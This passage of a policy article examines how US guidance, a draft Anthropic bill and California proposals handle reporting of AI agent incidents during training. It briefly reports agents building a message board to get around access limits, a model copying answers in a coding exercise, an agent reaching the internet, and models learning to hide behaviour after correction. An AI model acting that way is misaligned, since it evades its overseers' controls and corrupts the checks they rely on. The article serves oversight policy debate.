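The federal document most relevant to training is voluntary. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Hoefer points out that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

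This definition is far wider than SB 53's because it doesn't require deception, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The message board that OpenAI's agents built during training would very probably qualify, since the agents used it to get around limits on their access. A model that copies a published answer in a coding exercise probably wouldn't, unless the developer had forbidden it and the breach was significant. The guidance also covers near misses, as does the definition of an incident in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

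According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask labs to save model weights, logs and reasoning, analyze what went wrong, and notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. They also ask labs to share details with the public where appropriate and as early as feasible. If an incident happens in training, they ask labs to be careful when repairing the model, because a clumsy correction could teach it to hide the behavior better.

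Following this advice would give a lab a detailed file on its own failures, which is what a plaintiff wants. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, written by a lawyer, notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege and recommends that companies put investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. It also predicts that the practices in the guidance will become a benchmark for whether a lab behaved reasonably. A lab that ignores them could then look negligent.

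The co-founder of a security company argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance is written for labs, although about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He counts roughly 30 accounts from four labs, and more than 80 when he adds other documented cases. He sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but he makes a fair point that the guidance offers little help to a business that discovers someone else's agent in its systems.

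Who receives the reports also matters. Labs are supposed to share them with the National Security Agency and CAISSI, a small NIST center. The center has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research, and former officials say its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Pilots trusted NASA because it was competent and had no part in punishing them, but a lab might doubt that either is true of CAISSI.

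### Anthropic's bill and Newsom's framework

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The bill would also protect whistleblowers. These measures would make hidden incidents more likely to come out, and under the rule that should matter more than a modest fine.

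The bill's effect on reporting of training misbehavior would depend on what counts as a major incident. Baker Botts says the bill borrows language from California's laws. If it also borrowed SB 53's definition of an incident, most cheating in training would remain unreported. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Labs would follow one national rule instead of several, but states could no longer require more.

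California may ask for more anyway. On November 18, the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation to close what it called a gap in federal oversight. They include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026). Ongoing oversight could do more than another reporting deadline if it let officials inspect records before anything went wrong. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also argue that California needs to get enough information about serious incidents, and they stress independent checks on companies' claims.

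### Could a lab refuse on free-speech grounds?

A company required to publish or report something can argue that the government is forcing it to speak. Elon Musk's xAI has made this argument against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their models' training data. A federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The appeal was pending in July 2026.

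The nonprofit LASST, which later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed a brief supporting California. LASST compares the summaries to ingredient labels. Courts usually allow the government to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, and LASST wants the Ninth Circuit to apply that lenient test here.

The case's reasoning could affect incident reports, though the case isn't about them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled that California probably couldn't make online companies write reports assessing how their services might harm children, even though the reports would go to the state in confidence. The court objected to making companies give an opinion on a disputed subject. A duty to report that an agent reached the internet on May 26 should be much easier to defend than a duty to explain how far the event raised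 the risk of catastrophe. SB 53's rule on deception requires something close to that judgment about risk. A wider duty based on plain facts would therefore be easier for engineers to apply and might also be safer in court.
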